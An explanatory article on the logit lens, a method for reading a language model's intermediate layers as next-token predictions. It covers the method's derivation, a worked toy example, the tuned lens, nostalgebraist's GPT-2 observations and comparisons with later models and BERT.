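# The logit lens: reading a language model's intermediate layers, from GPT-2 to later model families

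## What the logit lens computes

The logit lens is a method for inspecting the intermediate stages of a language model's computation. A typical language model predicts the next piece of text by passing numbers through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and then converting the last layer's output into words. The logit lens applies that same conversion to the output of a middle layer, which shows what the model would have predicted if the computation had stopped there. The method needs no training or extra data.

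The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in August 2020, in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *interpreting GPT*. The post applied it to GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before. The lens has since become a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks. In GPT-2, the guesses it reads from intermediate layers gradually turn into the model's final one. In several later model families, it produced little that was legible. Understanding how that could happen requires knowing exactly what the lens computes and what it ignores.

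### The parts of the model

GPT-2 and most language models since are decoder-only transformers. They read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). Models differ in how they split text. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

An embedding matrix replaces each token with a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2, and the model adds information about the token's position. The result is the first hidden state at that position, and it then passes through the model's layers. Each layer has two sublayers. Attention brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, but not later ones, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Both add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The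 hidden state after any layer is therefore the sum of the first hidden state and every update so far, and many papers call it the residual stream for that reason.

After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

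GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses the same matrix to embed the input and, transposed, to produce the output. A commenter on the 2020 post doubted this because a popular software library gives the two matrices different names. The author replied by pointing to the lines of OpenAI's code that use one variable for both purposes. Tying made the lens a natural idea, because a matrix that translates between tokens and vectors at both ends of the network might also translate the vectors in the middle. But the lens needs only the output matrix, so it is equally well defined for a model with untied embeddings.

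The model makes a prediction at every position, and the prediction at position *i* is for the token at position *i* + 1. An input of N tokens therefore produces N predictions, for tokens 2 to N + 1, even if the user cares only about the last. This confuses newcomers, including philosophy graduate students who tried the lens in a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran, because a chat window doesn't show a prediction at every position. A good lens readout at the position of "cat" is a word that could follow "cat".

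### From the layer equation to the lens

Write $h_\ell$ for the hidden state at one position after layer $\ell$, with $h_0$ for the embedding, and $F_\ell$ for everything that layer $\ell$ computes and adds. Then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

(Strictly, $F_\ell$ also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions, through attention. The notation leaves this out.) Apply the equation over and over, from layer $\ell$ up to the last layer $L$, and the output logits become

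$$\text{logits} = \text{LayerNorm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big)\,W_U ,$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. So far this is exact, whichever layer one starts from. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, get the logit lens from it in one move, by setting the sum of later updates to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U .$$

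At the last layer, there are no contributions from later layers to leave out, so the lens returns the model's actual output. Because this match is guaranteed, it is not evidence that the readings from earlier layers are meaningful.

The assumption of zero also appears in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), a paper on relational reasoning, but it would fail badly for some models. The 2020 post gives the example of a network that performs exactly GPT-2's computation, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives in some arbitrary way. This network would lose no information and produce the same final output, but the lens would return gibberish at every layer except the last. The training objective doesn't rule out such a network, but the additive design makes it unlikely, because a layer that merely adds to its input tends to leave the rest of the vector in the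 same coordinates.

Experiments also give some support to the view that layers make small successive corrections. Belrose and colleagues took Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer model from the research group EleutherAI, and replaced one layer at a time with the identity, so that the layer added nothing. Only removing the first layer did serious damage. But a lens reading at layer 10 of the same model drops 22 updates at once, which is a much more drastic change than dropping one.

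The remaining piece of the formula is the normalisation. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, writes it as

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries of $x$, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors that rescale and shift each entry separately. RMSNorm, a common alternative, does the same without subtracting the mean.

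People differ slightly in how much of the model's final normalisation they apply. The plots in the 2020 post show each layer's output after the division by $\sigma$ but before the learned pointwise scaling. More recent work tends to apply all of it, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) does for models that run the same layers repeatedly. People also read the hidden state at different points. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which uses the lens on models counting characters, reads it twice per layer, once before the attention and once before the feed-forward network, and normalises any vector that has not already been normalised.

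The 2020 post opens by calling GPT's predictions "a linear function" of the activations in its final layer. This is true of the logits as a function of activations already divided by $\sigma$, apart from the constant that $\beta$ contributes. It is only approximately true for the hidden state before normalisation, because $\sigma$ depends on the hidden state. Heimersheim points out that $\mu$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can be folded into the weights of neighbouring layers, which leaves the division as the only non-linear part.

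Researchers often treat that part as linear anyway. *CoRect* (2026), for example, does so to write the final logits as an approximate sum of contributions from all layers. This approximation can cause large errors. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) estimated each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit in the smallest GPT-2, first with $\sigma$ frozen and then by subtracting the head's output and normalising again. Over 1,000 sequences, the two results differed by 49% of the average effect (95% interval 30 to 66%). In a version of the model that they had retrained to work without the division, the error was zero. The error arises when credit for a logit is divided among components. The logit lens avoids it by computing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ afresh from a whole hidden state, so its formula involves no linear approximation.

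### A worked example

Take a model with a hidden dimension of 3, three layers and a vocabulary of four tokens: cat, sat, ran and the. (A hidden dimension of 2 would be too small. Subtract the mean of two unequal numbers, divide by their standard deviation, and the result is always 1 and −1 in one order or the other.) Let $\gamma$ be all ones and $\beta$ all zeros, and let the unembedding matrix be

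$$W_U = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 2 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 2 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

with the columns standing for cat, sat, ran and the, in that order.

The current token is "cat". The embeddings are tied, so the first hidden state is the first column, (2, 0, 0). The three layers add (−1, 0, 2), then (0, 2, 1), then (0, 3, 0), giving hidden states of (1, 0, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (1, 5, 3). These updates are invented for the example. In a real model, each layer would compute its update from its input.

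The vector at layer 2, (1, 2, 3), has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √(2/3), about 0.816, so normalising it gives (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Multiplying by the matrix gives logits of −2.45 for "cat", 0 for "sat", 2.45 for "ran" and −1.22 for "the". Their exponentials are 0.09, 1, 11.58 and 0.29, which add up to 12.96. Dividing each by that total gives the probabilities. The same steps produce the other two columns of the table.

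| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 (the output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 5, 3) |
| Normalised | (0, −1.22, 1.22) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (−1.22, 1.22, 0) |
| Logit of cat | 0 | −2.45 | −2.45 |
| Logit of sat | −2.45 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Logit of ran | 2.45 | 2.45 | 0 |
| Logit of the | −1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Probability of cat | 0.077 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Probability of sat | 0.007 | 0.077 | 0.847 |
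| Probability of ran | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.073 |
| Probability of the | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.073 |
| Top-1 token | ran | ran | sat |
| Rank of sat | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| KL divergence to the output | 3.99 | 1.93 | 0 |
| Perplexity, if the text continues with "sat" | 150 | 13.0 | 1.18 |

The last four rows show the usual ways of comparing a readout with something else, and they disagree. The top-1 token, the one with the highest probability, stays the same between layers 1 and 2 and then changes. The rank improves at every step. It is the position in each readout of the token that the model finally prefers, whether or not that token is correct. Here the token is "sat", which ranks fourth, then second, then first.

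KL divergence uses the whole distribution. With $p$ for the final output and $q$ for the readout at some layer,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} .$$

For layer 2, the four terms are roughly 0.00, 2.03, −0.18 and 0.09, which add up to 1.93 nats, or 2.79 bits if the logarithms are base 2. KL divergence changes when the two distributions are swapped, so it is not a distance. For layer 1, it is 3.99 nats in the direction used above and 2.37 in the other, so two papers that report "the KL" may be reporting different quantities. The 2020 post, in its main plots, and Belrose and colleagues both put the final output first.

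Unlike the other three measures, perplexity compares the readout with the actual text rather than with the model's final output. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the readout gives to the true next token. The example has only one position, so there is nothing to average (Belrose and colleagues averaged over 16.4 million tokens). If the text continues with "sat", perplexity falls from 150 to 1.18, in agreement with the other measures. If it continues with "ran", perplexity is 1.12 at layers 1 and 2 and 13.7 at the output, so the early layers score better than the finished model. A low perplexity at some layer can therefore mean either that the readout resembles the final output or that it happens to be right where the output is wrong.

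Because of the normalisation, doubling the layer 2 state in the example to (2, 4, 6) leaves the readout unchanged, whereas a linear function would double every logit. Some accounts write the lens without the final normalisation, including a survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In this toy model, omitting it would keep the tokens in the same order, but only because the entries in each column of $W_U$ happen to add up to 2. The probabilities would still change, with "sat" getting 0.96 at the output instead of 0.85, so KL divergences from the two versions are not comparable.

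### Where the normalisation sits

The derivation relied on the hidden state being a plain sum. That holds for pre-LN transformers, in which each sublayer normalises its own input and adds the result to an untouched hidden state. The original transformer of 2017 had the other arrangement, post-LN, in which normalisation comes after the addition and acts on the hidden state itself. For one sublayer $G$ the two are

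$$\text{pre-LN: } h + G(\text{LN}(h)) \qquad\qquad \text{post-LN: } \text{LN}(h + G(h)) .$$

Pre-LN and post-LN differ in how they treat the shortcut, the path by which the old hidden state bypasses the sublayer. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) presents a design, Keel, that normalises in both places, and classifies it as post-LN because Keel's shortcut carries a normalised signal.

In a pre-LN model, setting the later updates to zero leaves the hidden state unchanged, so only the final normalisation remains. In a post-LN model, the vector must still go through two normalisations for every remaining layer, each with its own learned scaling. If these are skipped, the vector reaches the output matrix in a form that the matrix never received in training.

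In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapt the logit lens to Leela Chess Zero, a chess-playing network with a 15-layer post-LN transformer. They set the attention and feed-forward outputs of all later layers to zero but keep the later normalisations, with their learned scaling $\gamma$, and the fixed factor by which this architecture multiplies the shortcut. They drop the normalisations' biases $\beta$ to stay close to the standard lens, in which later layers add nothing. They recompute the mean and standard deviation at each step from the truncated vector instead of reusing the values from the full run.

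To check that the result was meaningful, they had the readouts from different depths play chess against each other. The rating rose from 351 for the bare input to 1,117 after the layer they number 11, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. This shows that the repair can work, but not that it would work as well on text, because a chess network that reads all 64 squares at once is quite different from a language model.

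This issue rarely arises with language models. Belrose and colleagues noted in 2023 that pre-LN was by far the more common design among leading models, and they excluded OPT 350M, a small Meta model, from their comparison because it is post-LN.

### The tuned lens

Setting the later updates to zero is an arbitrary choice, as Belrose and colleagues observe, since those updates may be far from zero on average, and a model may encode the same information differently at different depths. Their alternative, the tuned lens, inserts a learned correction before the readout:

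$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell) .$$

Each layer gets its own matrix $A_\ell$, which changes the coordinates of the hidden state, and its own vector $b_\ell$, which stands in for the average of the missing updates. The model stays frozen. The correction initially has no effect, and training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ over 250 steps to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final output and the readout. Because the target is the model's own output distribution rather than the true next token, training does not reward the correction for learning facts about language that the model does not have. Training a full set of corrections took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

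Researchers sometimes prefer the plain logit lens even though the tuned lens matches the final output better. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* uses the plain lens because it studies how close a hidden state already is to one from which the answer can be read directly, and the tuned lens would compensate for the processing still to come. Barez and colleagues add that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps of a computation more than the logit lens does. But the tuned lens is safer for measuring how much a middle layer's state has to do with the eventual prediction, and a gap between the two lenses at some layer suggests that the plain one is misrepresenting the state there.

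### What a readout leaves out

The 2020 post cautions that the lens shows only part of what is going on. One reason is that later positions also draw on the hidden state through attention, and the information they use may not resemble a guess at the next token. This information does affect the 50,257 scores, but a person looking at the few highest ones could not recognise it.

The normalisation also hides the length of a hidden state, which determines how far a later update can turn it. In the toy model, (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) give identical readouts. Adding the third layer's update, (0, 3, 0), changes the first to (1, 5, 3), and the output becomes "sat". The same update changes the second to (10, 23, 30), and the output is still "ran". Two positions with the same readout may therefore differ greatly in how easily later layers can change their output.

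The other gap concerns whether the model uses what the lens reads. *Beyond the Training Horizon* notes that a high score shows that a hidden state is aligned with some value under the model's own readout, but does not establish that later computation relies on that value. Testing this requires an intervention such as activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Lincroft and colleagues describe a simple case, using a prompt about the city where the Colosseum stands, which normally produces "Rome". When they replaced one of its hidden states with the layer 20 state at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the answer changed to "Paris". The lens had ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third for the transplanted state, so a prediction based on the top-1 token would have been wrong.

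There is still evidence that readouts are related to what the model does. Belrose and colleagues searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions that most affect the tuned lens, erased each in turn by replacing its value with the average, and measured the effect on the model's real output. Directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model (a rank correlation of 0.89), and no direction was important for the lens but unimportant for the model. In a related test on Pythia 160M, they changed hidden states and compared the shift in the readout with the shift in the output. The two shifts pointed in more similar directions at later layers, and at every layer the agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the plain one.

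## GPT-2: predictions that form gradually across layers

The logit lens came out of hands-on work with GPT-2, during which nostalgebraist noticed that the middle layers gave readable output. nostalgebraist had not seen anyone else report this, so *interpreting GPT* described it and included a notebook in which readers could explore it. Most research on the insides of transformers at the time dealt with attention, which shows where a position gets its information. nostalgebraist wanted to show what GPT "believes" after each step, rather than how it gets there within the step.

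### The passage and the plots

The main demonstration used the largest GPT-2, which has 1,558 million parameters and 48 layers. The text came from the middle of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which OpenAI had published earlier in 2020, a year after GPT-2, so GPT-2 could not have memorised it. The model had all the preceding text as context, but the plots cover only two consecutive stretches of ten tokens each.

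Each plot is a grid with a column for each position and a row for every other layer, to save space. Layers are numbered 0 to 47 from the bottom. Each cell contains the top-1 token at that layer and position, and its colour shows that token's logit. An outline marks the cells that match the model's final choice. The input token is below each column and the true next token is above it, with an asterisk if the model predicted it correctly. A second set of plots replaces the logit with the rank of the final token, and a third replaces it with the KL divergence from the final output.

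### From nonsense to better guesses

Reading up the columns, nostalgebraist describes a general trend in three phases. The very early layers sometimes give nonsense, such as "Garland" where nothing in the context suggests it. Later layers give shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses. The logit of the top-1 token tends to rise steadily across the layers, with some refinement in the last few.

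The post adds that some of the phases are sometimes absent, and it doesn't specify the layer at which one should end and the next begin. This makes the scheme hard to refute, because it fits both a column that starts with a sensible guess and one that shows nonsense for several layers first. The phases are better treated as a description of how the plots tend to look than as stages every prediction must go through.

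The early guesses for the GPT-3 abstract were mostly wrong, but often in understandable ways. After "We train GPT-3", one guess was "000", which would turn the name into GPT-3000. After "GPT-3, an", where the actual next token is "aut", the start of "autoregressive", the lens returned "enormous" and "massive". Both words describe GPT-3 fairly, but "massive" is a shallow guess in the post's sense, because it is the right kind of word for the position but can't follow "an".

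At the next position, after "an aut", the readout was first "oreceptor" and then, in later layers, "oregressive", the correct continuation. An autoreceptor is a receptor through which a nerve cell responds to the chemical it releases itself, so the first guess was a valid way to finish the word. The second also suits a text about language models.

As the readout converges on the model's final output, it does not always get closer to the truth. After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" for a while and then a comma, presumably as in "175,000". The actual next word is "billion", so "million" is arguably the better guess because it makes the number a large round quantity. The comma is the endpoint in the plots because it was GPT-2's final prediction.

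Looking only at the top-1 token can make predictions seem to form more suddenly than they do. A column could show the same wrong word for ten layers while the final token rose from 5,000th place to second. The rank plots show this kind of rise. In most columns, the final token was already near the top by the middle layers, if not yet first, and nostalgebraist concludes that the network has "got the gist" by then. The plots' colours don't distinguish ranks beyond 100, so any shading short of that limit means the token is in the top 0.2% of the vocabulary.

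This evidence is weaker for common tokens. A comma is among the most frequent tokens in English, so a readout that reflected only overall word frequencies would also rank it highly. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, similarly warns that a few tokens can dominate the distribution at some layer without reflecting the hidden state's function. The 2020 plots include no baseline that would separate the effect of frequency from that of context. The objection is much weaker for "oregressive", a rare token that would hardly rank well anywhere except after "aut".

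The KL plots compare full probability distributions instead of tracking one token's rank. Apart from a large jump at the first layer, which is related to what happens to the input token, the divergence from the final output shrinks smoothly with depth. nostalgebraist first described the distribution as jumping once and then moving steadily towards the final output. A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that KL divergence is not a distance, and nostalgebraist agreed in an addendum that describing the change as a path was misleading. The plots still show that later readouts approximate the output better than earlier ones, but they can't show that the hidden state moves in equal steps or in a constant direction.

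### Repetition and late answers

Two other examples in the post concern repetitive text, and in both the answer appears only in the later layers. GPT-2 tended to get stuck in loops, generating the same words over and over. nostalgebraist ran the lens on such text to find where in the network the pattern becomes apparent. Readouts from the upper half of the layers predicted the repetition, but those from the lower half did not, even after the words had repeated several times.

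The second text was a pair of sentences about the word "plasma". The first starts with "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and gives one meaning, a state of matter. The second starts with "Other times, when people say", and GPT-2 correctly predicted that "plasma" would come next. The token ranked poorly until the very last layers, where it rose to the top. This surprised nostalgebraist, since the phrase "when people say" occurs twice and the simple rule of continuing a repetition would have given the answer at once.

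The post describes the lower half of the network as unable to see the repetition, but the readouts don't show this. An early layer could detect that the current phrase has occurred before and record the fact in a form that doesn't affect the leading tokens. A later layer could then use that record to copy the right word, and the lens would show nothing until it did. The example establishes that the repeated word becomes a leading candidate in the upper half, but not where the network detects the repetition.

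Both cases also show that the "gist by the middle layers" pattern does not always hold. At most positions in the GPT-3 abstract, the model's final prediction already ranked high halfway through the layers, but "plasma" did not, even though a human reader would find it much easier to predict than "oregressive".

### The claim about "predictive space"

These plots led nostalgebraist to a broader conclusion, labelled as more speculative, that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space". On this view, the model converts each input token into a guess about the next token almost immediately. The remaining layers then refine that guess using the guesses at other positions, which are also still changing.

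The post argues for it from a trade-off. The vector at position *i* starts out representing token *i* and has to represent token *i* + 1 after a fixed number of layers, so the longer it resembles the input, the fewer layers are left to build the prediction. The post also discusses the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that people had interpreted as repeatedly refining a guess. It notes that GPT, unlike the Universal Transformer, has no separate encoder for its input, so it has to process the input and refine the guess in the same vectors.

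In the comments, nostalgebraist worked out what would follow if a strong form of the claim were true. Suppose that GPT-2 fails to predict a surprising token at position *i*. In the late layers, position *i* holds a bad prediction of that token, while position *i* + 1, where the token actually stands, already holds a prediction of the token after it. No late-layer vector would then hold a clear record of the surprising token, so the model should predict poorly just after surprises. nostalgebraist had considered compensating for this during text generation by mixing the embedding of the actual token into the late layers. But GPT-2 performs well in such situations, as the "plasma" example shows, and nostalgebraist decided that it was premature to assume the change was needed. This counts against the strong form of the claim, since information about the actual tokens must survive somewhere, whether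 or not the lens displays it.

A more basic difficulty is that the lens turns any vector into scores for tokens, so its output always has the form of a prediction, whether or not the hidden state consists mainly of predictions. Kongmanee makes a similar point about the middle layers, which may be refining features or reweighting contextual information in ways that the logits don't capture.

The refinement part of the claim has better support, though from another model. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the layers of Pythia 6.9B push the hidden state in a direction that reduces the model's error. They compared each layer's update with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the error grows fastest. An update that reduces the error should have a negative cosine similarity with the gradient. At every layer, the similarity was negative at least 95% of the time. It was never more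 than 0.05 in size, but random vectors would have a similarity much closer to zero in a space with over eight million dimensions (the hidden states of a whole sequence taken together). So each layer does tend to improve the prediction a little, though it may also do much else.

The word "believes" raises a separate problem. Belrose and colleagues argue that one can't treat the sequence of readouts as a belief changing in response to evidence if the lens is biased, meaning that at some layer it gives certain tokens too little probability on average over a corpus. Someone who knew the bias could predict the direction of the next revisions and profit by betting on it, which shouldn't be possible with a rational agent's beliefs. They measured a large bias on a GPT-Neo model. The 2020 post doesn't rule out the same bias in GPT-2, because detecting it requires corpus-wide averages, which the post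 doesn't include.

### How much a few plots can establish

The post's evidence comes from a handful of passages, mostly run through one model. nostalgebraist chose the passages and judged by eye which guesses were sensible. The post includes no averages over a corpus, no count of how many positions follow the three phases, and no comparison with another readout to show how often a guess looks sensible by chance. It was published on a forum without peer review.

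Commenters did some of the work of reviewers. Besides the correction about KL divergence, their comments led the author to add plots that compare each layer with the input instead of the output. The notebook also made the results easy to check at first, but a later commenter reported that changes to Hugging Face's library for running transformers were interfering with the code.

None of this makes the observation wrong. A single clear example, such as "oreceptor", is enough to show that a middle layer of GPT-2 can give readable guesses, but claims about what happens "in most cases" or generally by the middle of the network need many more.

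In a preprint, the independent researcher Kongmanee applied the lens to a smaller model, the 12-layer GPT-2, and found the same pattern, though again on only one sentence: "Hinton is a prominent figure in the field of artificial intelligence and deep learning". The early readouts were plausible but mostly wrong, the correct token tended to appear around the middle layers, and the later layers raised its probability. The readouts for "in" after "figure" and "of" after "field" were correct from an early layer onward.

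Kongmanee then ran a larger experiment on question answering, in which the model received three or five documents and only one contained the answer. For each question, Kongmanee recorded the first layer at which the correct token ranked top and the layer after which it stayed there. Averaged over ten runs, the gap between these layers was smaller when the relevant document came first or last than when it was in the middle. Accuracy was also higher when the document came first or last. The correct token may therefore reach the top in GPT-2, lose that rank and regain it several layers later. How long this lasts depends on the layout of the prompt, which a single grid of top-1 tokens from one passage cannot show.

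### GPT-2's perplexity by layer

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues supplied the missing corpus averages by computing the perplexity of lens readouts at every layer for several GPT-2 models, among others. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's validation data, so they used text from the Pile, a large public collection that EleutherAI had assembled to train its own models. The GPT-2 perplexities are therefore not directly comparable with those of models that the paper tested on held-out text from their own training data, but the way perplexity changes from the first layer to the last can still be compared.

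The paper plots the GPT-2 results as curves but gives no table of values. It describes the plain logit lens as working "reasonably well" for GPT-2 but failing on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT. It also summarizes the 2020 finding as a "roughly" monotonic convergence to the final answer, since predictions at individual positions sometimes move away from that answer for a few layers. Top-1 accuracy shows the same trend as the perplexity curves. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), which covers 204,800 tokens, the lens's accuracy on the 12-layer GPT-2 never falls from one layer to the next.

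The curves also change the interpretation of the first phase. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across all the model families tested, including GPT-2. It corrects each layer with only a matrix and a vector, so the information it recovers must already be present in the hidden state in a fairly simple form. Some of the apparent nonsense in GPT-2's early layers was therefore a failure of the readout, and those layers held more of the answer than the 2020 plots suggest.

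Perplexity can also mislead because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A layer whose top-1 tokens look sensible can still have high perplexity if it gives the true token a tiny probability at some positions. The early guesses could therefore be "often sensible", as the post describes them, even if perplexity at those layers is high.

### From forum post to standard tool

A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, had introduced essentially the same method a few months before the August 2020 LessWrong post, and suggested that people cite both. But the LessWrong post caught on, and the same commenter guessed, without giving any statistics, that it was the site's most cited post in the academic literature. Other posts linking to it date from September 2020 to July 2026 and cover subjects as varied as a Go-playing network, arithmetic in language models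 and the detection of hidden behaviours. In May 2021 nostalgebraist published a second notebook that extended the method to other models, including GPT-Neo, and to the separate contributions of attention and the feed-forward networks.

According to Belrose and colleagues, researchers were using the lens in two different ways by 2023. In one, Halawi and colleagues applied it to hidden states, as nostalgebraist's post had done, to study prompts with worked examples that gave wrong answers. They found that the wrong examples often affected the predictions from earlier layers less than they affected the final output.

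Geva and colleagues (2022), among others, applied the unembedding matrix directly to the model's weights. A feed-forward layer adds multiples of a weight matrix's columns to the hidden state, so each column has the same length as a hidden state and can be multiplied by the unembedding matrix to list its highest-scoring tokens. Some of these lists form recognisable groups, such as prepositions or countries. Geva and colleagues used the lists to make the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 less toxic by strengthening selected columns. Belrose and colleagues tried a variant that switched off the columns with the most toxic lists. The share of toxic completions from OPT 125M fell from 50% to 43% with the logit lens and to 39% with the tuned lens, but GPT-2 of the same size showed no significant change. A readable list of tokens therefore doesn't guarantee that editing the column will have the expected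 effect.

Logit lens plots still use almost the same layout as the originals. Lincroft and colleagues (2026) describe the standard plot as a heatmap over layers and positions, with each cell showing the most probable token and one number, which may be a probability, a rank or an entropy. Barez and colleagues illustrate the lens with a repeating sequence of the form A B C A B. In their hypothetical 12-layer model, C enters the top 20 at layer 6 and ranks first only at the end.

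Much recent work computes statistics from the cells instead of inspecting them. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) stores the 256 most probable tokens at every layer for each token a model generates, and uses them to find the depth at which the top-1 token becomes final. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares the layer-by-layer accuracy of the readouts in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it. The paper calls its method a "tuned logit lens", but its formula has no trained correction and is the plain logit lens, so readers comparing results across papers should check the equation as well as the name.

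Some researchers look at only a few tokens. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions and uses the lens to rank only the four answer-option tokens. This is a much easier test than the one in the 2020 rank plots. A random ordering would put the right option first a quarter of the time, and the right option may beat the other three even when thousands of unrelated tokens score higher. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* follows the correct answer through the layers of models that miscount characters to find where they suppress it.

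*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applies the logit lens to two models that take speech as input, and measures how often each layer's top three tokens include the model's final top prediction. Qwen2.5-Omni reached 40% in the middle layers and climbed towards 100% from layer 21 onwards. Kimi-Audio scored zero until layer 19, then rose steeply. Kimi-Audio's transition, at least, is far more abrupt than the one nostalgebraist described for GPT-2, even though this test accepts a match in the top three tokens instead of only the first.

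In the Apple study *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a particular object. They recorded the tuned lens scores of just two answer tokens at every layer and trained simple classifiers on those scores. The classifiers could recover much of what the full hidden states contained about the image, including properties the question had not mentioned. The post's caveat that the lens shows only part of what is in the activations still holds for a person reading the top-1 tokens, but the scores across layers can carry far more information than those tokens suggest.

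## GPT-2 and BERT: what happens to the input token

In January 2020, seven months before the GPT-2 post, Kao, Wu and colleagues at National Taiwan University applied much the same method to BERT. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020), they passed the states from every hidden layer to the model's own output layer, with no extra training, and recovered most of the input text. When GPT-2's hidden states are decoded the same way, the input token nearly disappears after a single layer. Much of this contrast follows from what each model learns to output. The rest prompted a discussion under the GPT-2 post about whether GPT-2 discards its input.

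### BERT's output layer on every hidden layer

BERT reads a whole sentence at once, so each position can draw on words to its left and its right. It is trained to restore damaged text. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of those with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. BERT must then output the original token at each picked position. The classifier that does this has its own hidden layer, while GPT-2's output step is only a normalisation and a matrix. BERT is also a post-LN model, so the derivation of the lens from a plain sum doesn't apply to it.

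Kao and colleagues left their test sentences unmasked, because that is how people use BERT on practical tasks, and counted how often the decoded token matched the input token at the same position. On SST-2, a dataset of film review sentences, most models scored above 80% at their intermediate layers. These included BERT-base and several sizes of ALBERT, a BERT variant that uses one set of weights for all its layers. The static embeddings, the vectors before any layer has acted on them, scored lower, as did BERT-large, especially in its earlier layers. Two other datasets gave similar results. Fine-tuning a model for a task affected only the last few layers.

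One of the test sentences was "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements." Four of the 13 readouts are below, with "##" marking a fragment that continues a word.

| Layer | Decoded sentence | Parts of the input it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | ##ningtonme s a bittersweettrix lyrical mixfine elements. | "it", the apostrophe, "and", "of" |
| 3 | it was s a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements. | the apostrophe |
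| 8 | it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements. | none |
| 12 | .'s a sadseet and lyrical mix of elements. | "it", "bittersweet" |

The tokens that layer 0 gets wrong are all common ones. Layer 8 reproduces every token correctly, but the last layer is less accurate, with "sad" in place of "bitter". That substitution is consistent with learning to fill gaps from context. Training rewards BERT for repeating a visible token at only about 1.5% of positions (a tenth of the 15% selected for prediction), so it only weakly favors exact copying.

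Skip connections, the shortcuts around each layer, could help explain the high scores by carrying the embedding to the top, but Kao and colleagues doubted that they were the full explanation. BERT-base and BERT-large both have skip connections and the same kind of normalisation, yet their accuracies differ widely. Skip connections therefore don't guarantee a good reconstruction, though they may still be necessary for one. The poor result at layer 0 also counts against the idea that the output layer is just decoding an embedding carried up from the input. If it were, accuracy should be highest at layer 0, where the embedding is unchanged.

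The authors took the results to mean that each layer changes its input only a little, and they tested this by duplicating layers. They extended a 12-layer BERT to 15 layers by inserting a copy of each of the first three layers directly after the original. For ALBERT, they applied the shared weights more times. Without further training, the output layer could still reconstruct the input from the top layer of most of the deeper models. ALBERT-large reached about 80% even at 50 layers, but ALBERT-xxlarge did poorly. Belrose and colleagues later ran the reverse test on Pythia, removing layers instead of repeating them.

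Kao and colleagues also fine-tuned the deeper models. Accuracy rose by 0.6% on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and the F1 score rose by about one point on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD 2.0. Scores on SST-2 barely rose. These improvements are weaker evidence about the original layers, because each copied BERT layer could develop its own weights during fine-tuning, which gave the deeper models more capacity.

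### The same token or the next one

A high score in this experiment means something different from a good lens readout in GPT-2. BERT's target at position *i* is token *i*, so on unmasked text, a state that still encodes the input is already close to the right answer. GPT-2's target is token *i* + 1, so a state that still reads as token *i* is nearly always wrong, because text seldom repeats a token immediately. The BERT study therefore measures how well the states preserve the input, whereas a GPT-2 readout gets closer to the model's output as it becomes less like the input.

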